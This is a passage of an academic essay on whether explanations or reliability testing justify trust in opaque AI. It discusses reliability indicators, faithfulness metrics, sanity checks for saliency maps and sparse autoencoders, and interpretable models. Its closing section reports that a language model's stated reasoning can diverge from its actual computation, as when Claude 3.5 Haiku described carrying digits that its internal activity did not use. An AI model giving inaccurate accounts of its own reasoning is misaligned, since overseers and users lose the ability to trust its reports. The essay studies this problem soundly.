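Reliabilists also argue that explanations can't justify trust. A heatmap comes from a second program, which may be as opaque as the first and may ignore variables that matter. A third program could explain the second, but Durán and Pozzi argue that this can end only if people reach a program they can survey, by which time there are too many programs for the exercise to be useful, or accept one of the programs on faith. The same regress arose with Baum and colleagues' Matchmaker.

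This argument proves less than it seems to, because if a good record can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explainer. The difference is that a biopsy shows when the classifier was wrong, and there is rarely an equivalent check for explanations. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, compares an explanation to a translation from German offered to someone who knows no German and so cannot tell whether the translation is good. Testing has the advantage wherever it is easier to establish that an output is correct than that an explanation is.

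### The indicators, applied to a skin-cancer classifier

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence, which reliabilists call reliability indicators: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán later added the scrutiny of a wider community. A hospital could apply them to its classifier like this:

| Indicator | What it involves | For the classifier |
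|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparing computed results with known solutions | Engineers run the program on inputs for which they have worked out the correct result |
| Validation | Comparing results with data from the world | Doctors compare its results with biopsies of moles it did not learn from |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether results are an accident of the model | Engineers retrain it with other settings and see whether the results change |
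| History of implementations | Choosing methods that have worked and avoiding those that failed | Developers use a design with a good record in medical imaging |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the design, data and results | Dermatologists check that its categories and training labels make medical sense |
| Community scrutiny | Letting others test, dispute and replicate the results | Other hospitals repeat the trial and a regulator reviews it |

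Indicators can also count against a system. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing a catastrophe. An inspector could have found these problems without an explanation of why the machine gave any particular dose.

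Durán and Pozzi give BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, as an example of community scrutiny. The system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team then advised caution for those patients. The debate improved the recommendation without anyone examining the system's internal workings.

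The theory does not specify how much weight to give each indicator or how many are enough. Durán and Pozzi worry about a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available dominate the verdict. Durán and Jongsma are also unclear about explanation. They say more transparency is not always necessary, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" and propose it as an additional indicator. The first statement fits their theory better.

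Validation also has the advantage that people can calculate how strong its evidence is. Suppose the classifier is right about 300 moles in a row. A system with a 1% error rate would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and one with a 0.1% error rate would do it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The perfect record is therefore about 15 times as probable if the classifier has the lower error rate. Nobody can do this calculation for most explanations, because nobody knows how often a bad system would come with an equally good explanation.

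Rare failures are a problem because testing for them takes many cases. By the same arithmetic, the hospital would need about 30,000 correct results in a row to get equally strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Durán and Pozzi describe a generally reliable medical system that wrongly classifies one cancer patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable under reliabilism, and they leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it.

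These calculations assume that the tested moles are like those the classifier will be used on, and that someone knows the right answers. Several of the main objections to reliabilism challenge one of these assumptions.

### When explainability fosters trust

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) accept much of reliabilism and ask what explanations could add. Their account has three parts.

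The first is justification. A doctor's belief that a system is trustworthy needs good support, which reliability indicators can provide.

Ferrario and Loi take the second idea, causation, from Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Warranted trust can have two sources. Intrinsic trust arises when people can observe how a system reaches its decisions and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. For example, a dermatologist might see that the classifier responds to the irregular border of a mole, as she would. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluating the system's behaviour by a trustworthy method, such as a well-designed trial. Explanations mainly serve intrinsic trust, while reliabilists rely on the extrinsic kind. Ferrario and Loi add that a causal link does not guarantee the right amount of trust, since a doctor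 might trust the classifier less when it gets worse and still trust it far too much.

The third part is monitoring. Ferrario and Loi say that people trust a system only to the extent that they rely on it without monitoring it, which is stricter than defining trust as willingness to rely. They call trust "paradigmatic" when the person also believes the system is trustworthy.

They then combine the three parts. Explainability fosters trust in a system if and only if

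1. it helps to justify and to cause the belief that the system is trustworthy, and
2. because of this belief, the person monitors the system less.

Paradigmatic trust requires that a person refrain from checking a system because of their belief in it. A doctor might have read about a system's excellent test results and wish he could check its outputs, but not be free to do so. He has a justified belief and does little monitoring, but he does not have paradigmatic trust, since he refrains from checking only because he has no choice.

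Ferrario and Loi distinguish four kinds of doctor:

| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified belief that the system is trustworthy** | A trained doctor who has used it many times and knows its error patterns | A careful doctor who finds it useful but watches for obvious errors |
| **No justified belief** | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used it |

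To foster trust, explainability would have to move doctors towards the top left cell. Ferrario and Loi doubt that it can justifiably do so, because it seems to fail both conditions.

Tests show how often a classifier's results are right, whether or not anyone can explain them, but an explanation of how it reached a result does not. Explanations may help engineers find bugs, but it is the improved system's test results that justify trusting it. Ferrario and Loi conclude that people should not consider an explainable model tested on limited data more reliable than an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

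The second condition fails because a doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept a result is monitoring the system. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes trust as a disposition to put questions about reliability out of mind, whereas explanations are useful only to people who keep asking those questions. One of its suggestions is to assign trust and deliberation to different people.

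The argument about monitoring depends heavily on the definition of trust. A doctor who checks a heatmap and then acts on a result she would otherwise have ignored has become more willing to rely on the system, which most people would call an increase in trust. The argument about reliability is better, but it assumes that the tests cover the conditions in which doctors will use the system.

### Trust in the doctor and the system together

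Explanations look more useful when the question is whether patients should trust a doctor who uses AI. Ferrario and Loi call the doctor and the system an "AI-user dyad", or pair. Because the patient trusts both, the doctor's monitoring of the system can make the pair more trustworthy.

Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier about a skin lesion. On average the classifier is more accurate than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. A heatmap then shows that the pixels that contributed most to its result are far from the lesion. She concludes that the classifier has probably made a mistake and follows her own judgment. If she is right, the explanation has made the doctor and classifier more accurate together, without making the classifier itself more accurate. They call this an apparent paradox because for the public to trust AI, it must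 trust some users not to trust AI fully.

Ferrario and Loi also think explainability can substitute for evidence of how reliable a doctor and a classifier are together. Hospitals can test a classifier on thousands of stored images, but data on how each doctor performs with it is harder to collect, and hospitals are unlikely to show patients such data. However, explainability is a good substitute only to the extent that doctors can use explanations to detect errors. Ferrario and Loi argue from general considerations and leave it to experiments to determine how well doctors can do this.

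In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) uses a similar observation against reliabilists. Reliabilists care about outcomes, which depend on how people act on a system's advice, and in some experiments people with a more accurate system made worse decisions. A hospital that tests only the classifier therefore hasn't tested whether its staff make good decisions with it.

Reliabilists can reply by testing the pair. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose a reliability indicator for this purpose. A doctor and a system achieve complementarity on a set of cases if

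L(pair) < min{L(doctor), L(system)}

where L is the loss, a measure of error. For example, if the doctor is wrong in 20% of cases, the classifier in 12% and the pair in 9%, they achieve complementarity. A history of such results gives patients and regulators a reason to accept the pair's diagnoses.

Complementarity is relative, so a doctor and a classifier that are wrong half the time together still achieve it if each does worse alone. Overall results can also improve while those for some group of patients get worse. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want complementarity reported alongside other indicators. They also want to know how much effort the improvement took, since a small gain may not justify long deliberation over every case.

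### Formal proof as a rival to explanation

For ordinary software, formal verification can provide stronger evidence than testing. It involves stating a property precisely and proving mathematically that a program has it. The proof covers every input to which the statement applies, not just those that someone tested. A proof could establish that Baum and colleagues' sorting program sorts every list correctly without showing whether it uses "less than" or "greater than". Durán counts formal verification among the successful practices that support a claim of reliability.

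CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005 for the programming language C, was an early large success, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it as a landmark. Correctness proofs have long been too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make verification much cheaper and considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

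Nobody has to trust the language model that writes a proof because, as Kleppmann explains, a separate program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small, and people have verified it. Baum and colleagues left open how to establish that the generator is trustworthy. Their Matchmaker had to be trustworthy because nobody could check its choices. Proof checking solves this problem because a machine can check every step of a formal proof. A checker is extremely unlikely to accept a proof of a false statement, so an accepted proof has an enormous likelihood ratio in favor of the statement being true.

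A proof has that ratio only for the exact statement proved. Suppose engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, crashes with other causes, or the correctness of the program's answers.

People can also prove the wrong statement. If the sorting program only had to produce output in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the requirement. For a hiring system, nobody can write down what makes an applicant the best, so there is no complete statement to prove. Engineers might prove something narrower, for example that changing the entry for race never changes the ranking, but the system could still use postcodes as a substitute for race.

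### Right answers for the wrong reasons, and changed conditions

A system can do well in tests for reasons that should worry its users. Durán discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions and the rest showed people who were convicted or wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán reads as about 95% correct. Strictly, the score is the probability that the network rates a random person from the criminal group as more criminal than a random person from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

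Durán argues that the network still fails by reliabilist standards, however accurate it is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any accepted body of knowledge about them, so it fails the requirement for expert knowledge. This standard requires more than good test scores, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. Durán and Pozzi describe the same network as reliable because it is accurate, but say it cannot be trusted.

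The notion of propensity offers a solution. Without scientific grounds for connecting faces with crime, there is little reason to expect the network to succeed beyond those photographs. Its score could also mislead people even if it were just as accurate on other photographs. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so 84% of the people it flags will be innocent.

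Changed conditions have caused trouble in medicine too. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, appeared to succeed in the United States, though critics have said that IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally. The natural remedy is to test it again in each new place.

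But hospitals cannot test every change, so they need to know which changes matter, which depends on what the system responds to. Suppose doctors at one clinic place a ruler beside any mole they find suspicious, and the classifier learns to respond to the ruler. It could pass every test at that clinic and then miss cancers at a hospital where nobody uses rulers. Further tests would eventually expose the fault, but a heatmap might reveal it before it harmed anyone. Explanations can therefore help reliabilists decide what to test, even if trust ultimately depends on the test results.

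### Outputs that nobody can check

Robbins divides AI outputs into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. People can verify some outputs independently, as when a biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, and others by their consequences in a game with clear winners. When the program AlphaGo played move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, human observers thought the move was strange or bad, but the rest of the game showed it was brilliant.

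Robbins's main example of a non-verifiable output is the choice of the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, someone else might have done better, and hiring committees reasonably disagree about what "good" means. Robbins also counts the output of generative AI as non-verifiable. Readers can check the factual claims in a generated text, but this does not make the text as a whole correct or incorrect.

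A system cannot build up a record of being right if nobody can tell which of its outputs were right. This limits reliabilism most in areas such as hiring, where people most want explanations. Testing can still help there, because reliabilists need evidence only of a general tendency. An employer could fill some vacancies with the system's choices and others with recruiters' choices, then compare how the new employees perform. The comparison might show that the system picks good candidates, though not that it picks the best ones. Testers can also check whether the system selects different groups at different rates. Buijsman reports the philosopher Krishnan's argument that such data are enough to identify bias without any explanation.

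Robbins does not think explanations can justify trust where testing cannot. They may have scientific value, since an unexpected feature in a cancer classifier could suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test. But a rejected candidate cannot judge whether an explanation from a second opaque program is accurate. If Robbins is right, neither testing nor post hoc explanation can justify full trust in a system that picks the best candidate.

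### Decisions that need a justification

Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on an algorithm's result. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would respond to a high risk by giving antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and defend their choice on grounds of safety. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

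Durán and Jongsma would fill the gap with deliberation between doctors and patients. They think doctors need to be able to explain the treatments and their risks, but not the algorithm. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. This is a good reply when the system supplies a fact and people decide what to do about it. It works less well when the system's output is itself a judgment about what someone deserves. In hiring, for example, a rejected applicant can ask whether the system treated her fairly, even if it performs well on average.

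Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. Nobody needs a weather forecast explained before using it, but someone who is refused a loan should get an explanation, so opaque AI should not make loan decisions. The "catch" is that an explanation helps only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins argues that they could then program those considerations directly, without machine learning. This goes too far, because a bank may know that income is an acceptable consideration and race is not, without knowing how best to weigh income against debt.

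Buijsman proposes a compromise: people must be able to explain the final decision, but the AI that supports them can remain opaque. The AI should not effectively make the decision and leave a human to check it. It can help in other ways, so long as the human can justify the result without referring to the AI. A recruiter might use an opaque system to find promising applications she had overlooked, and then choose among the applicants for reasons she can state. She could explain her decision to everyone she considered, but not to an applicant the system never showed her.

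## Whether the match between explanation and system can be measured

Baum and colleagues want a system to report its reasons accurately, and Speith wants information that is faithful as well as useful for judging the system. Both demands assume that someone can find out whether an explanation is true. However, people who receive an explanation of an opaque model usually have nothing to check it against. If they knew how the model reached its result, they would not need the explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?*.

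Researchers can easily measure how often a simplified stand-in for a model gives the same outputs as the model. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls this external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the way the model decides.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that US officials use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, an explanatory model that relies on race could closely reproduce the predictions of a system that never uses it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this possibility when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS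 depended on race.

Internal fidelity is harder to measure. Researchers can test an explanation method on a transparent model, where they know the correct explanation, but Velmurugan and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on a more complex model. More often, researchers change the features that an explanation picks out and see how the model's output changes.

### Three measures that disagree

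Let s(x) be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, such as the probability it gives to "reject" for an application x. Infidelity measures how well a feature attribution predicts changes in this score. A tester changes the input by a random amount I and compares the predicted change with the actual one:

Infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of numbers in the attribution, and φ·I is the sum of each number multiplied by the change in its feature. Lower infidelity is better.

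The other two measures apply to a selected set of features R, such as the two with the highest attributions:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the features in R)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the features in R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features alone almost preserve the model's score, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing those features lowers the model's score sharply.

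In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, each of which is either present or deleted. These are the scores that matter:

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
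| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |

Deleting feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and deleting feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The table below compares three attributions for the full input. To calculate infidelity, the tester deletes one feature at a time, each equally often. For the other two measures, R is the two features with the highest numbers.

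| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Attribution A has zero infidelity because its numbers match the four drops exactly. B is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. Yet A comes last on both other measures, while B has the best sufficiency and C the best comprehensiveness. This happens because feature 1 has a large effect only when the other features are present. Deleting it from the full input lowers the score by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1.

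The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the reversals, so the example doesn't show how common reversals are. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that existing quality metrics do rank explanation methods inconsistently, and that developers can make their own method look particularly faithful by choosing a metric that favors it.

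### What the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures, including these three, in a common form:

Faithfulness of e = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with the comparisons ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation. Anyone who designs a measure has to choose three things:

- ν, the comparisons: which altered inputs to set beside the original.
- ℓ, the assessment: which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour.
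- 𝒜, the aggregation: how to combine the assessments into one number.

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the selected features are deleted. AOPC is the average drop as more and more of the top-ranked features are disturbed. Infidelity is the average squared error when the explanation is used to predict how random changes to the input will change the output.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree mainly because the requirement is incompletely specified, and each measure completes it differently. They think this matters more than researchers having rival ideas of faithfulness, or measuring one exact quantity with different errors. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are accurate, but a bare list of features doesn't specify the claim. "Features 2 and 3" could mean that the score depends on those features or that they are enough to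 support it. In the example, B's pair is better than C's on the second reading and worse on the first, and both verdicts are correct.

On this account, the people who use an explanation have to specify what it should tell them, given its form, its purpose and any rules that apply, so looking for one true measure of faithfulness is a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit.

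The argument is convincing for the measures it covers, but Shanklin and colleagues consider only measures that compare the model's scores on original and altered inputs, and they limit their conclusion to these. They mention a rival standard, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Baum and colleagues need something like this standard, because measures that use only inputs and outputs cannot tell the fair system from the unfair one in the postcode case.

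### Agreement as a substitute for the right answer

Scientists who can't check a result directly often look for agreement between methods that are prone to different errors. The biologist Richard Levins wrote that truth is "the intersection of independent lies", and Schuster and Boge apply this idea to explanations. They first require explanation method robustness, which means that each method gives consistent explanations in comparable cases. They then require explanatory robustness, which is agreement between different methods.

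In the criteria, E(z) is one method's explanation of case z, where a case is an input and its output. F(z) is a second method's explanation of z, converted to the same format. D is the distance between two cases, d is the distance between two explanations, and the Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context.

| Criterion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness, part 1 | d(E(z), F(z)) < ε | Different methods explain the same case alike |
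| Explanatory robustness, part 2 | If D(z, z′) > γ, then d(E(z), F(z′)) > ε′ | Their explanations of very different cases differ |
| Method robustness, part 1 | If D(z, z′) < α, then d(E(z), E(z′)) < δ | One method explains similar cases alike |
| Method robustness, part 2 | If D(z, z′) > β, then d(E(z), E(z′)) > δ′ | It explains very different cases differently |

The second part of each criterion rules out methods that give much the same explanation whatever happens. Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version, which requires only that very different cases be unlikely to get similar explanations. Parallel criteria apply to explanations of whole models.

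Popular explanation methods often disagree with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a refused loan for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses came from people who either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

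Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't always mean that one is wrong. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. For example, two versions of SHAP both credit features by estimating what the model would do if some of them were unknown. One version fills the gaps with values from a reference group, and the other with values typical of people who share the known features. Suppose a hiring system uses postcodes and never uses race. The first version gives race no credit, but the second gives it some, because knowing someone's race helps to guess their postcode. An applicant who saw both results would think they contradicted each other, though each is right about the quantity it computes.

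A single method can also give inconsistent explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and the same case, which is the easiest test of consistency. Measures based on the size of the attributions can miss this disagreement, because the sizes may look stable while the top-ranked features change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a milder problem, in which sorting numerical inputs into three ranges shifted about 5% of SHAP's total attribution. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. Some explanations changed substantially although the prediction did not.

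For whole models, the criteria depend heavily on what counts as a similar model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions. If similarity means similar outputs, SHAP fails the self-agreement test. But the models may work differently, in which case SHAP should give them different attributions. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing outputs, though they add that the models' architecture may sometimes need to be considered too. If only outputs are compared, a method that correctly told the two postcode systems apart would fail.

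### When every method agrees and is wrong

Schuster and Boge introduced the requirement of self-agreement because several methods can agree on a false explanation. The requirement catches some of these cases. For example, two methods that only trace the outlines of objects in a picture will agree perfectly, but they will also give the same result for completely different models, so they fail the second part of method robustness for whole models.

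Explanations that share other errors can still meet all four criteria. Suppose two methods both report the correct attributions with every plus and minus sign reversed. The methods agree in every case, and reversing the signs leaves the distance between any two explanations unchanged, so if the correct attributions meet the criteria, the reversed ones do too. An applicant would read that her experience counted against her when it counted in her favour. Schuster and Boge concede that consistency does not ensure correctness. They leave the question of how often robust explanations are correct to experiments with known answers.

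Haufe and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation matches the system but still misleads people. Suppose a test understates the ability of applicants from one group by 10 points, and a hiring system adds 10 points to their results. An applicant from that group who scores 60 and an applicant from outside it who scores 70 then both receive 70. If ability doesn't vary with group membership, the system's scores don't either. Haufe and colleagues use the term "suppressor" for a feature like group membership here, which is unrelated to ability but helps the system remove an error from another feature.

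LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. Deletion-based measures confirm the result, because the system becomes less accurate without the suppressor. The methods correctly show that the calculation includes group membership. But it would be wrong to conclude from their agreement that the system favours one group over another equally able one, or that group membership predicts ability. Whether the explanation is accurate depends on what people take it to mean, as Shanklin and colleagues' account would predict.

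Agreement can still be good evidence if the methods' errors are independent. Suppose two methods each identify the most influential of ten features correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. They are both right in 49% of cases and agree on a wrong feature in 1%, so a feature they agree on is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that a shared assumption leads both to the same wrong feature in 20% of cases, and that their errors are independent in the rest. Each method can still be right 70% of the time, but a feature they agree on is then right only about 75% of the time, which is little better than using one method alone.

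When several explanation methods gave similar results on a set of German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) sensibly treated this as evidence that the pattern was not an artefact of one technique. It used disagreement to show analysts where to look more closely. The value of agreement depends on how it came about. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, and agreement arranged by developers in this way is not independent confirmation. A high score can also mislead. In one test in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME scored a perfect 1.00 for how well differences between explanations matched differences between models. But LIME had named the same dominant feature for almost every model, so there were hardly any differences to test.

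### Randomization tests

Another approach is to ruin the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, in some runs layer by layer from the output down. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, so it did no better than chance on new images. A saliency map that looks the same afterwards cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

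Maps from simple gradients (the "vanilla backpropagation" in Speith's table) and from Grad-CAM changed substantially, so these methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model. For integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the experimenters randomized several parts of the network, although the pluses and minuses in the map no longer matched the original. A person judging the maps by eye could easily have accepted an explanation of a randomized network.

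*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the earlier tests with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Simple gradients passed, and so did guided backpropagation, whose earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the task.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes a more basic problem. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a method that produces random noise gets an excellent score. A faithful map may also stay partly the same for good reason. If the lower layers of a network filter out the surface of a lake, the lake remains irrelevant however much someone scrambles the layers above. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which ones mattered, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed several methods that had scored higher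 in the randomization test. They still accept that a good explanation should depend on the model, but they reject the test as a way of ranking methods.

Researchers have since used similar tests on explanations of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People hope to recognise these features as concepts, which would help with the job Baum and colleagues gave to the Extractor and the Matchmaker. Usually another language model writes a description of each feature, and researchers score it by how well it predicts when the feature is active.

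In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied autoencoders to language models and to copies with random values in place of the learned ones. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings, even though the features seemed to differ. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments and did not become more abstract in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) is more encouraging. On most measures that used labelled concepts, autoencoders did significantly better on a trained model than on a random one.

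Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at or near random values almost matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise edits to the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 features they had chosen, so the true features were known. In the more realistic of two versions of this experiment, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%.

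This is strong evidence that a good reconstruction score doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found the right features. It is weaker evidence about how often autoencoders fail on real models, whose features may not resemble the artificial ones. Haufe and colleagues recommend such benchmarks with known answers, but warn that they can show that a method is bad without being able to fully validate a good one.

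### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin proposes using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones. Such a model provides its own explanation, so there is no gap between explanation and system to measure. Rudin describes one with three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of its forms will contain at least one mistake.

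Rudin also argues that separate explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and people could use it instead. This is true of explanations that try to reproduce everything the model does. A narrower statement, such as "changing the entry for race would not have changed April's ranking", can be completely true without replacing the model.

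Rudin rejects the common belief that simple models are less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped Rudin's team more, because it let them find and correct errors in the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a similar example from credit scoring, where the statistician Hoadley tried many ways of making models more complex and saw no improvement.

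*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. It also cites a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, but in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

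Simple models have other drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Simple models are also less profitable, as Rudin acknowledges, because a company can't easily charge for each prediction from three rules that anyone could apply. And a model may be called interpretable but be too large for a person to follow. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the model with the best average rank belonged to a well-known interpretable type, but it consisted of 3,273 entries in lookup tables. Rudin, citing earlier research, says people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two. Someone would have to summarise the table entries for a rejected applicant, and the summary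 could be wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from data in tables. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. The case for simple models is therefore strongest in areas such as lending, hiring and criminal justice, where the inputs have names that people understand.

Haufe and colleagues object that even a simple model can be misread. The hiring system that adds 10 points for one group is about as transparent as a system could be. An applicant who saw the rule would know exactly how the system calculated her score, but not whether the 10 points corrected an unfair test or gave some people an unfair advantage. She would also need to know how the test performs for each group, which is a fact about the data and the world that no description of the model contains.

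## Whether language models report their own reasons accurately

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences, which read well whether or not they are true. Suppose April's employer has a language model rank the applicants, and the model writes that April came last because she lacks relevant experience. She can understand this much more easily than a log of artificial neurons, but she still doesn't know whether her experience affected the ranking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* calls a model's account of its own output a "self-explanation".

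### Reasoning before an answer and accounts after it

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and computes each one from all the text so far. If it writes out its working before it answers, the working becomes part of the input to the answer and can influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm and then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm, so the written 13 can help to produce the 30. An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot have helped to produce that answer. The model computes such an explanation from the question, the answer and any working.

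A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which covered cases such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup.

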